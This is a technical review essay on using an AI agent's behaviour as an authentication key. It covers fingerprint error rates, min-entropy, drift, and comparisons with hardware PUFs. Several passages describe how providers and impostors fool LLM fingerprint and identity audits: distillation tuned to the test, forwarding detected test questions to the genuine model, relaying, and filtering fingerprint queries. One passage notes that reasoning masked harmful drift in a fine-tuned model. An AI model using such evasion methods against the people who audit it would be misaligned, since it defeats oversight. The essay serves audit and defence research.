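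Across 56 published models, Stemma matched 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones. It matched 93.5% when the researchers varied how the models were deployed. The method is useful to a company that suspects someone has copied its model.

### From error rates to bits

Even with 99% accuracy, these results provide few bits for a key. If B were distinguished only by which of Bruckner's 165 models it used, and all were equally likely, the limit set by copying would be log₂ 165, or about 7.4 bits.

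| Study | Models | Ceiling, if all are equally likely | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 165 | 7.4 bits | 7.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 56 | 5.8 bits | 1%, counting only unrelated models |
| Wang and colleagues | 45 | 5.5 bits | 0 of 990 pairs |
| Yan and colleagues | 25 | 4.6 bits | 10%, under any of 20 names |
| *Who Is Behind the Harness?* | 24 | 4.6 bits | 12–15%, under any of 16 names |
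| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 | 3.9 bits | no rate given |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | 3.8 bits | no rate given |

The fingerprint's errors lower the figure further. An impostor who picks one of Bruckner's models at random gets in 7.3% of the time, so the resistance to a single blind attempt is −log₂ 0.073, or about 3.8 bits. On average, the impostor needs about 14 attempts. With eight questions, the resistance is 3.2 bits. For comparison, a random four-digit PIN has about 13 bits, and cash machines still rely on keeping the card after a few wrong entries.

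A better fingerprint can't help much here. Wang and colleagues' test accepted no impostors, yet its upper limit is still 5.5 bits.

High classification accuracy doesn't imply high min-entropy, because accuracy measures how often an observer who has seen a reading can name the model behind it. If half of all agents ran the same model, Yan and colleagues' questions might still identify every model 99% of the time, but an adversary who guessed the popular one would be right half the time, so the min-entropy would be 1 bit.

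Highly accurate identification can make behaviour a worse key. In the experiments with websites, the observer was the adversary. If B's security depended on keeping its model secret, B would lose that security to any site that could identify the model from 30 answers.

Adding up the entropy of the answers would also be a mistake. In Bruckner's data, a model's answers to a typical question had about 1 bit of Shannon entropy, but this is random variation that B can't reproduce either, so 40 questions wouldn't give a 40-bit key.

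### Why asking again doesn't multiply the odds

If 7.3% of impostors pass one test, the share that passes five will be higher than 0.073⁵, which is about one in 480,000. That figure assumes each impostor passes or fails by luck, independently each time. But an impostor mostly passes because its model resembles B's, and it will still resemble B's in the next test.

Suppose 12 of the other 164 models behaved almost exactly like B's and the rest were clearly different. A randomly chosen impostor would have a 7.3% chance of running one of the 12. If it did, it would pass no matter how many times the test was repeated, because repeating the questions only reduces the error that comes from small samples.

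The benefit of adding questions shrank quickly in Bruckner's results. With one question, the equal error rate was 23.3%. If eight questions gave eight independent chances to catch an impostor at that rate, about one impostor in 115,000 would get through, but the measured rate with eight questions was 10.6%. Going from 16 questions to all 40 reduced it only from 9.5% to 7.3%. A new question helps when it reveals a difference that the earlier ones missed, which is why Yan and colleagues put so much effort into choosing theirs.

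### Impostors who aren't trying

None of these false accept rates comes from an impostor trying to pass as a particular model. The impostors in Bruckner's trials are other models giving their usual answers. An adversary would at least start with the model whose answers are closest to the target's. For Palmyra X5, that model is Qwen, which would pass at the threshold where the average impostor succeeds 7.3% of the time.

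An adversary who knew which model B ran could rent it and pass 92.7% of the time at that threshold, as often as the genuine model does. Bruckner makes no cryptographic claims for the method, and argues that someone who matched a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would more or less have to be running that model. That would reassure a customer who wants to know which model is answering, but A needs to know which supplier is running it.

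Studies that tested unfamiliar models show that rejecting an impostor is quite different from naming a known model. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and checked whether its sessions could be detected as unknown. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to name when it was included in training, was among the hardest to detect when it was left out. The detector did worse than chance on it in three of the four sets of tasks.

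In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, the system wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the runs by four unfamiliar models as coming from one of 16 known models. It accepted and correctly named only 71% to 76% of the runs by the known models. A stricter setting cut the false accepts to 2.5%, but the system then accepted and correctly named only 59% of the known models' runs.

Yan and colleagues found that unknown models became harder to reject as the list of known models grew. A longer list gives an unknown model more models to resemble. With five models on the list, their system rejected 97.9% of trials by unknown models. With 20, it rejected 89.9%. In both cases, they aimed to reject 5% of genuine trials.

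In these last two studies, an impostor counts as accepted if it passes under any name on the list. Passing as one particular model is harder on average, but an adversary can choose a model closely related to the target. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of trials, even though neither model was imitating the other.

### Two agents on the same model

None of the seven studies tests whether two instances of the same configured agent can be told apart. They all label their data by model, and one also labels it by harness. If two companies ran the same model in the same harness with different instructions, the correct label for both agents would be the same in every study.

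The closest these experiments come to comparing two instances is the genuine trial, in which researchers compare a model with itself and the method succeeds if it finds no difference. Wang and colleagues likewise treat the system prompt as something that shouldn't affect the result, and their low false-alarm rate shows that tool choice carries little information about the prompt. To tell B from a fraudster's agent on the same model, A would need a fingerprint that is sensitive to differences between instances, such as their system prompts.

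Some results suggest that such a fingerprint could exist, because they show that configuration affects behaviour. The 67% false-alarm rate in one of the text-based tests means that it usually detected a system prompt added to an otherwise unchanged model. The rewritten browsing instructions and OpenClaw's security notice also changed what agents did.

However, noticing that a prompt has changed is much easier than telling a thousand prompts apart. Many purchasing agents probably have similar instructions, and two prompts that differ in wording may produce the same answers. To test whether such agents can be told apart, someone could collect prompts and memories from several hundred owners, run them all on the same model and harness, and enrol each agent with the same questions. Asking the questions again would show how much each agent's answers vary and how often they fall within another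 agent's tolerance. The impostors should include agents that run the same model with a typical prompt for the job, since a fraudster would start with one of those. I expect the error rates to be much higher than in the comparisons between models, but nobody seems to have measured them.

### Checking that a service runs the model it claims

The methods are much better suited to detecting model substitution, a problem that many of their designers had in mind. A company that rents out a large model can save money by serving a smaller or more compressed one under the same name. Wang and colleagues cite an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't match the reference, and another in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. One of those endpoints offered GPT-5 but served a much smaller open model.

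In this setting, an impostor that doesn't try to imitate the genuine model is fairly realistic, because the company wants to cut its costs and running the genuine model to pass the test would cancel the saving. The company could still recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor would have to vary the wording of the questions and mix them with ordinary requests.

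Bruckner estimates that an audit of 240 one-word answers costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents. A customer can repeat the audit every day without access to the model's weights or the company's cooperation.

An error rate of 7.3% is far too high for a key but can be good enough for auditing endpoints. Suppose one endpoint in ten serves the wrong model and an auditor tests 1,000 of them. The test flags about 93 of the 100 bad endpoints and 66 of the 900 good ones. Only about 58% of the flagged endpoints are bad, but so are fewer than 1% of those that pass.

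Real audits will probably do somewhat worse, because the trusted reference usually comes from a different host. In Bruckner's data, a random genuine comparison was closer than a random impostor comparison 97% of the time when both samples came from the same mix of hosts, and 88% when they came from different ones. A failed check is a reason to ask the host what it is running, but it doesn't prove that the host has cheated.

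B's owner could use such a test to check whether its rented model had changed without notice. A could use one too, if its contract with the supplier specified a model. In both cases, the test would check the model after another method, such as a signature, had established whose agent it was.

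## Experiments on observing and copying a fingerprint

The people and programs an agent deals with all see some of its behaviour. Even an eavesdropper who can't read an agent's messages can learn something from their size and timing, which encryption doesn't hide. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used only sizes and timings to work out which of 50 agents a person was using.

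One study divided recordings of encrypted traffic into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network to identify the agent from those counts. An agent that generates images, for instance, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. The network's macro F1 was 0.866 when it chose only among the 50 agents. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also came from agents outside its training data.

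The eavesdropper's task was fairly easy in this experiment because the researchers wrote prompts that made each agent use its main tools. They note that an email-writing agent may answer a casual question about health as an ordinary chatbot would. The 50 agents were also different products rather than differently configured copies of one product. Still, an eavesdropper who learns which product B is can often sign up for the same one.

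B's customers see much more, because they can read its messages. Someone who wants to pass as B could replay B's earlier answers, run a copy of B, train an imitator on B's outputs, or forward the questions to B and return its replies.

### Replaying answers and running a copy

Replaying recorded answers works whenever the questions stay the same. Suppose A checks B by asking the 200 enrolled questions directly, and a fraudster has a recording of an earlier check. The recorded answers differ from the enrolled ones in about 12 places, as B's next answers would, so the recording passes about as often as B does. With three recordings, the fraudster could take the majority answer to each question and differ in only about 2 places, fewer than B usually does.

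In the design where B answers the questions in private, A sees only a signature. But B is a sales agent and talks to strangers, so a fraudster who knew the questions could pose as a customer, work the questions into several conversations, and run Rep on the answers with the public helper data. B's answers might change somewhat in the middle of a conversation about prices, but Rep tolerates some changes. Keeping the questions secret would again require storing a secret.

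Running a copy of B defeats the scheme by the definition of Rep, and tests on public models show the same thing. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested three fingerprinting methods on models whose weights anyone can download. The methods accepted the genuine model in 77% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the method. An impostor who downloaded the same weights would pass equally often. To copy B, the impostor would also need B's prompt and memory, or a configuration that gives similar answers.

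### Training an imitator

An adversary without the right model can imitate it through distillation, which means training another model on the right model's outputs. Zhang, Li and Wang used distillation to simulate a company that sells access to a large model but secretly serves a smaller one.

They trained small models on the answers of larger models from the same family. They also had the small model produce several answers to each question, picked the one that their own version of the test scored as most like the large model's, and trained the small model on that too. The simulated company knew how the test worked and what kind of question it used, but not the exact questions. The table shows the range, across three families, of how often each model passed as the large one.

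| Test | Small model before training | Small model after training | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's identity | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Style of ordinary chat answers | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Statistical comparison of many answers | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

The statistical comparison was the hardest to fool. Its percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from 30 trials. One of the three models improved only from 10 passes to 12, which could easily be chance.

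Success on the style test didn't carry over to the identity test. A small Gemma model imitated a large Qwen model, and a small Qwen model imitated a large Gemma model. Both passed the style test more than 95% of the time, but they passed the identity test 0% and 6% of the time, respectively.

Training changed the fingerprint but hardly changed the models' abilities. The Gemma model that passed the identity test 95% of the time solved 9% of a set of school maths problems, while the large model solved 50%. A few maths problems would probably have exposed the Gemma model, but they wouldn't expose a fraudster imitating B, who can rent a model as capable as B's.

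Zhang, Li and Wang explain why such cheap training works with the mathematics of a single layer of a network. Let R be the difference between the large model's weight matrix and the small model's. Training adds a correction of rank r, which means that the correction can respond to at most r independent directions in the layer's input. The best correction then leaves an average squared error of at most

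‖R‖² × (λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + …)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the difference and the λs measure how much the test questions vary along each direction, from most to least. If the questions resemble one another, they vary along only a few directions, and the later λs are close to zero. A small correction can then fit them all, including questions that the imitator has never seen. A real model has many layers with more complicated steps between them, so this is an illustration and not a proof.

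An adversary's success depends heavily on whether they know the test prompts. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) examined this for attackers who retrain a model to escape recognition, rather than to copy another model's fingerprint. The fingerprint consists of prompts that make a particular model prefer one word to another. Attackers who knew the prompts and the word pairs could escape completely, but when they knew only roughly how the method worked, it still recognised nearly all the altered models.

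All of these experiments involve imitating or disguising a model, not a configured agent. An adversary that can rent the model B uses would start much closer to the target, because it would only have to reproduce the effect of B's prompt and memory.

### Forwarding the questions

In a relay, the fraudster opens one conversation with A and another with B, then passes A's questions to B and B's answers back to A. Every answer comes from B, so A cannot detect the fraud by fingerprinting the answers alone, however distinctive B is.

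The closest thing to a measurement comes from the same experiments on cheating providers. In one comparison, a small program screened for test questions and forwarded only those it detected to the large model. This raised the pass rate on identity questions from 4–12% to 35–70%. The pass rate on the style test didn't change, presumably because that test used ordinary chat questions, which the program couldn't identify as test questions.

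Ordinary questions don't help A, though, because someone posing as B can afford to forward everything.

Signatures can prevent relays because B can sign A's name and the details of their connection together with the challenge. The signature is then useless on any other connection. An answer about discounts or favourite animals isn't tied to A in this way. Putting A's name in the question wouldn't help, since the fraudster can edit the question before B sees it. Timing is unlikely to help either. A relay might add a tenth of a second, but language models often take several seconds to answer, varying by more than a tenth of a second between answers.

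### What fresh questions can stop

Asking new, secret questions each time stops replay, because the fraudster has no recording of the answers. It hinders an imitator only if the questions differ in kind from those the imitator practised on. It doesn't stop a copy of B, which works out the answers just as B would, or a relay, which gets them from B.

Fresh questions are also harder for A to use, because A has to know what B would answer. Helper data fits only the enrolled questions, so a fuzzy extractor can't check answers to fresh ones. A could collect B's answers to 10,000 questions in advance and use each question once, which would be enough for 50 checks of 200 questions each. A could also keep a copy of B to compare with, but then A could impersonate B.

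### Chips that answer challenges

Hardware engineers have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is typically a circuit whose responses to challenges depend on tiny accidental manufacturing differences. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, explain that even chips with the same design and manufacturing process respond differently. A manufacturer can record a chip's responses to many challenges before shipping it, then repeat one of those challenges later to check that the chip is genuine.

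The answers are about as noisy as B's. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite error rates of 1% to 5% per bit, compared with the 6% assumed for B. They add that a 10-bit response may have only about 8 bits of entropy, because some bits are biased or correlated.

In the simplest common type, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether their paths cross at one stage, and a circuit at the end reports which signal arrived first. There are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for anyone to record all the answers. But the answers follow a simple formula:

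r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

Each w is the fixed difference in delay between the two paths at one stage. Each x is +1 or −1, and anyone can compute it from the challenge. The 64 values of w therefore determine how the chip answers every challenge, and each recorded answer gives some information about them.

*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. An attacker knows from three recorded answers that w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₁ + w₂ − w₃ and w₁ − w₂ + w₃ are all positive, and has to predict the sign of w₁ − w₂ − w₃. Guessing "positive" is right about seven times in ten. For a 64-stage chip, machine learning needs about 2,000 recorded answers to predict more than 90% of new ones. Engineers call this a modelling attack, because the attacker learns a formula that gives the same answers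 as the chip, without duplicating the chip itself.

Designers responded by making the formula harder to learn. Some sent the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combined the answers with XOR. Attackers needed 30,000 to 80,000 recorded answers with four PUFs, and 2.4 million to 20 million with seven. Other designers let the result of an early stage influence later ones.

Attackers usually managed to break new designs. The Interpose PUF, from 2018, lasted until 2020, and another design from 2020 lasted until 2024. Designs that passed standard tests of randomness were often easy to model. Some attacks used the noise by sending the same challenge several times, because an unstable answer revealed that the race had been close. An adversary could likewise ask B a question repeatedly to find out whether B was nearly undecided.

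Until recently, the main way to judge a new design was to attack it. Fei and colleagues propose measuring how much a chip's recorded answers reveal about its other answers. They simulate a million random chips of the same design and group those that give identical answers to the recorded challenges. If the chips in a group also tend to agree on a new challenge, an attacker can predict the answer. The attacker's advantage is the chance of predicting correctly minus one-half, the chance of guessing correctly.

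A single recorded answer made other answers somewhat predictable. The bias was about 0.1 to 0.2 for arbiter PUFs and 0.02 to 0.04 for a design with feedback from earlier stages. Fei and colleagues also found a bias in the configurable tristate PUF, which nobody is known to have broken, and concluded that it is insecure. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that the answers are related in a way an attack might exploit, but not how many answers the attack would need.

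The method is also less reliable when there are many recorded answers. With 15 recorded answers, a million chips fall into about 33,000 groups of about 30 chips each. Random answers from 30 chips rarely split evenly, so even a perfectly random design would appear biased. The results for a single recorded answer don't have this problem, because each group contains about half a million chips.

Many recent PUF designs use light or unusual materials in place of ordinary circuits. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list one made of tiny wires that attackers predicted with less than 62% accuracy. Given the history of PUFs, this is better evidence about the attacks tried so far than about future ones.

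### Why a model is easier to copy than a chip

Another solution is to keep the PUF's answers inside the chip and use them only to regenerate a key, so an attacker has no recorded answers to learn from. This is the hardware equivalent of B answering its questions in private, and it works well for chips because they are hard to duplicate. According to Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, even the original manufacturer can't precisely replicate the physical properties a PUF relies on.

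A thief who has B's weight file can copy it, which is far easier than a modelling attack, so hiding B's answers doesn't protect against that thief.

An adversary without the files would find B harder to model than an arbiter PUF in one respect, since a language model has billions of weights and the PUF has 64 delays. But if B uses a public model, the adversary already has those weights and only has to guess the parts of B's prompt that affect its answers. If those parts came down to ten yes-or-no features, there would be 1,024 possibilities.

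Lyu and colleagues tried to give a model some of the uniqueness of the chip it was meant to run on. They added the response of the chip's PUF to the model's output scores as a faint pattern. Other models trained on those scores inherited the pattern, even when they had a different architecture. This helps an owner who has licensed a model to many customers find out whose device leaked it. It would be a weakness for authentication, because anyone could copy the pattern by training a model on the outputs. The experiments used models such as image classifiers and trained the copies on full numerical scores, so the effect may be weaker for agents that reveal only text.

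B's owner could of course use a PUF to protect an ordinary signing key, but B's behaviour would then play no part.

### Recovering a face from helper data

Stored helper data can also aid an adversary. Prabhakar and colleagues attacked face-recognition schemes in which this data reveals where each enrolled embedding lies within its cell. Assuming a thief had stolen everything such a system stores, they tried to reconstruct the users' faces.

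Researchers trained an image generator on public photographs paired with helper data, so that it learned to produce a face from helper data. They then gave it the helper data of people it had never seen, 1,000 from each of three datasets. With a scheme that handled the embedding in blocks of 8 numbers, more than 99% of the reconstructed faces were close enough to the originals to pass as the same person. With blocks of 24 numbers, the figure was 62% to 65%.

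One possible defence is to measure the position from a randomly chosen cell. This reduced the success of three older attacks to below 6%, but hardly affected the new one. If x is the embedding and c is the centre of the random cell, the system stores s = c − x. The attacker rounds s to the nearest cell centre and subtracts:

s − round(s) ≈ round(x) − x

The random centre cancels out, leaving the original position within the cell. The scheme had looked safer than it was because known attacks had failed against it, as had happened with PUFs.

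Prabhakar and colleagues broke another scheme when the same image had been enrolled twice. Each enrolment gave them 120 equations for the 180 numbers in the embedding, so two enrolments were enough to solve for all 180. They recovered the exact embedding for all 1,000 images they tested. A camera rarely captures identical images, but an agent may well give identical readings if its owner turns off the randomness in its answers.

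The proposed repair, Snapper-FE, splits the embedding into 21 blocks, rounds each block to the nearest cell centre, and stores only a hash of each rounded block, with no positions. A new photograph passes if at least 4 of the 21 hashes match. About 4% of the reconstructed faces passed, no better than random guessing.

The repair makes recognition less accurate. Across the three datasets, the system accepted 67% to 89% of genuine attempts, compared with 77% to 95% without protection. False accepts rose from about 1% to 4–5%. When several photographs were taken at each login, the system accepted more than 92% of genuine attempts, and false accepts fell below 2%.

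A false accept rate of 4% means that a thief with the stolen hashes could expect to find a matching face after trying about 25 photographs of strangers. The rate also conflicts with an assumption in the security proof. Prabhakar and colleagues used 32-bit hashes, for which the proof requires at least 30 bits of min-entropy in every block. But if 4% of pairs of strangers match in at least 4 blocks, pairs match in at least 0.16 blocks on average. One of the 21 blocks must therefore match by chance in at least about 0.8% of pairs, which limits that block's min-entropy to about 7 bits. The researchers leave impersonation and measuring the entropy of real faces to later work.

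An adversary could get plenty of training data for such an attack on agents by enrolling its own agents and observing the helper data they produce.

### Planted fingerprints

Developers can also give a model a fingerprint on purpose. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes the basic method, in which the owner trains the model to give a particular response to a private question and later puts that question to a service that may be using the model without permission. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* calls such a mark a watermark and keeps "fingerprint" for a model's natural traits, but many researchers use "fingerprint" for both.

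A planted response should be one that other models wouldn't give, and the owner shouldn't be able to invent the question and response after seeing what the model says. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) addresses this by using a hash function to choose the responses. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses. The owner then hashes each question together with all the questions and responses, and the result determines which response to plant for that question, so changing any question changes the response to every other.

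To claim a model, the owner reveals the questions, the responses and the hash function. The claim succeeds if the model gives at least two of the ten planted responses. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted response, it will pass about once in 22,000 tests. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) repeated the method on three small models, which gave 70%, 80% and 90% of the planted responses, while unmarked models gave none.

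Russinovich and colleagues argue that forging a claim without retraining the model is infeasible, because the chance of guessing all k responses is at most (1/256)^k. But the test requires only two matches out of ten, and a dishonest claimant could try many sets of questions. If a model's normal answers were all on the list of possible responses, about one set in 1,500 would produce two matches by luck. The owner could rule this out by publishing a dated commitment to one set before releasing the model. Russinovich and colleagues propose a related rule for rival claims, that the owner is whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version.

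A valid planted fingerprint is good evidence that a service's model descends from the owner's, but it doesn't show who is running the model. Owners plant fingerprints to recognise stolen copies, so a stolen copy has to produce the fingerprint too, whereas A needs a test that stolen copies fail.

Even for tracing stolen models, fingerprinting is unreliable when the host tries to avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes, most of which used planted fingerprints, against a host that altered the model's answers or filtered out suspicious questions. Every fingerprint question failed in eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% failed in the other two. The models remained useful for ordinary customers.

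Planted pairs are also a stored secret. B's owner has to keep a list of them, A needs the same list to check the answers, and anyone with the weights file can use the pairs it contains. Each pair is safe only until someone uses it. *OML* (2024) notes that a host that learns a fingerprint question can refuse to answer it. An impostor that overheard A's question and B's response could repeat the response. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) advises owners to assume that a pair becomes public after one test.

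Their solution is to plant many pairs of questions and responses. For each question, they exclude the most likely next words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick the planted response at random from the three most likely words that remain. These responses are unusual but still plausible, so the model needs less retraining to learn them. They planted 24,576 pairs in a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably reducing its performance.

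Suppose B used such a list to authenticate itself and always remembered its responses. An impostor who knew the method and the original model would have to guess among three responses to each question, so its chance of answering nine questions correctly would be about 1 in 20,000. At nine pairs per check, the list would last for about 2,730 checks. Each customer would also need a separate list, or one customer could impersonate B to another. An ordinary private key takes up far less space, and B could use it any number of times with every customer.

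## How far behaviour changes over time

An authentication scheme that rejects impostors is of little use if it also rejects B. Error correction and repeated questions can compensate for ordinary variation in B's answers, but not for drift, which changes the answers B usually gives. For example, if an update changes B's usual answer to a question from "yes" to "no", repeating the question will usually produce "no" again.

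To show that a model has drifted, a researcher must show that its behaviour changed more than it ordinarily varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so only a larger difference counts as drift.

### What can change

B's owner may edit the prompt, add a tool or switch to a newer model, and B's memory grows with use. The company that hosts the model may fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory) or move it to other hardware. B's owner may never hear about the host's changes.

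Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested how quickly such changes can be detected. Their system sends a hosted model the same 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the answers with a baseline. They changed the model's family, its version, its quantisation and the software that ran it, one at a time, and the system detected each change at the next reading. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 readings to detect. Behaviour was stable before and after each change, so it drifted in steps.

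The hardware a model runs on also affects its output. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified the type of graphics processor from a model's output in every case when the model always chose its most likely word, and in 58% of cases at a temperature of 0.9.

A change can be detectable but small. If a host's new processors make B answer "yes" 93% of the time instead of 94%, a sensitive test will eventually detect the difference, but B's key will hardly be affected.

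### Models measured at several dates

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Kaplan notes that they also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% of the time for one and 7.0% for the other. The 6% assumed for B is therefore realistic.

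In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted models change. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the host reported for the first token (a word or part of one) of each reply. They counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual fluctuation, and found 37 on 29 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Most of the changes were in open-weight models, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed any.

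The later study *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 cheap endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. In the most drastic case, according to the host's public log, the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

These studies show how often models change but not how far. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how far one model changed over a year. GPT-4.1 made 5,400 simulated investment decisions in September 2025 and another 5,400 in September 2026, under the same dated model name and with the same set of prompts in both rounds. The start-up was always the same, but its founder's name and university varied.

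Facchini measured each effect as the difference between two averages, in standard deviations. The advantage of having attended an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the advantage of a French name over a white American one fell from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the two effects were 0.38 and 0.07. Together, the nine effects in the study changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. The drift over a year was probably real but fairly modest. It's hard to say how many of B's yes-or-no answers a change of this size would flip.

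Facchini tested four models in 2025. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and the fourth model's host had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. An agent built on any of the other three would have had to change its model or its host.

A fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a Claude model's answers in June and August under the same identifier. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind that identifier. One component of the model's bias had halved, while a related one hadn't changed. The model's pattern of reasoning before answering had also changed. It reasoned first in 59% of runs in June, but in all runs when the researchers later requested maximum effort to recover the June behaviour.

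*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a much sharper change. It measures how strongly an evaluating model influences an agent's preferences. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the model name and concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. But the eight exact zeros might also be caused by a fault in the test, such as software that failed to read the evaluator's scores.

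Changes in reasoning matter because reasoning can hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions about topics such as self-interest. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the advice grew, but with reasoning on, they looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Similarly, B could still recover its key after fine-tuning if it reasoned first, but lose the key when its host shortened the reasoning to save money.

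### Long sessions and growing memory

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its model stays the same. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real programming sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. They copied the agent's state at 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions and then discarded it, so the questions couldn't influence the session. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say it has no preferences when the conversation is new, but choose Python after hours of debugging.

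After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower than after meaningless filler of the same length, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely their answers matched the usual assistant manner. Often, most of the shift had appeared by the first measurement. The shift usually survived compaction, in which the harness condenses the agent's history, but one short exchange reminding the model of its role reversed it in nearly all the models tested.

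B's owner can avoid this problem by always taking readings in a new conversation. But if B's memory helps distinguish it, the readings have to include that memory, which keeps growing. Ding and colleagues also found that a shuffled or unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the real one did. Much of this drift therefore doesn't reflect B's particular history, and it makes B harder to recognise without making it more distinctive.

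### How people compare

Human behaviour drifts too, and systems that recognise people by their typing have to cope with it. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from 2009 in which 133 people repeatedly typed the same password. Over 110 days, keystroke timing changed significantly for 66.7% of them.

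Yet the equal error rate of a simple recogniser that did not adjust for drift stayed at about 18.5% for 90 days. People's typing had changed, but not enough to make them noticeably harder to tell apart. Similarly, a statistically significant change in B's behaviour might not make B noticeably harder to tell apart from other agents.

Dibya and colleagues reduced the equal error rate to 3.77% with a neural network that adapts to each user, but its most important input was the day of the week, which an impostor can choose. On another dataset, a recogniser reached 95.0% accuracy when its training data included both of a person's sessions, but 86.4% when it was trained on the first and tested on the second. Tests that mix dates or take both samples on one day hide the effect of drift.

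People also change gradually, whereas an agent may get a new model overnight. A recogniser that adapts to small changes in someone's typing may not be able to do the same for B when all of B's answers change at once.

### What extra tolerance costs

A fuzzy extractor can tolerate more drift if it corrects more errors. The [255, 131] code in the extractor described earlier corrects 18 errors in a 255-bit reading, and the [255, 87] code from the same family corrects 26. With the second code, however, the sketch can disclose 255 − 87 = 168 bits instead of 124, so correcting eight more errors can reduce the min-entropy by a further 44 bits.

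To see what they buy, suppose an update changes B's usual answer to 13 of the 255 questions, about 5%. With the usual 6% of random errors, the expected number of differences rises from 15.3 to

0.06 × 242 + 0.94 × 13 ≈ 26.7

| | 18 errors corrected | 26 errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Key from a perfectly random reading | 53 bits | 9 bits |
| Key from a reading with 240 bits of min-entropy | 38 bits | none |
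| B fails before the update | 20% | 0.3% |
| B fails after the update | 99% | about 50% |

The stronger code leaves a key of at most 9 bits, and B still fails half the time after a small update. It also makes guessing easier, because each guess now covers about 2^27 times as many possible readings.

Taking the majority of three answers to each question makes room for drift without reducing min-entropy. It lowers random errors to about 1%, which lets the 18-error code handle the same update about 96% of the time.

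But no code can distinguish an updated B from a similar agent. Someone else's agent whose usual answers differ from B's on 13 questions will pass exactly as often as B does after an update that changes 13 answers. The tolerance must be larger than B's drift and smaller than the distance to the most similar agent an adversary could run. If a typical update moves B further than that distance, no tolerance will reliably accept the updated B and reject the adversary's agent.

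### Why the stable features tend to be shared

Another response is to ask only questions whose answers stay the same when the model is updated. But such answers often come from something the model versions have in common, such as their training data, and in that case every other agent on those models gives the same answers.

Such questions also carry little entropy. If 95% of agents give the same answer to a question, it contributes at most −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. Even if the answers to 255 such questions were independent, the whole reading would have only 19 bits of min-entropy.

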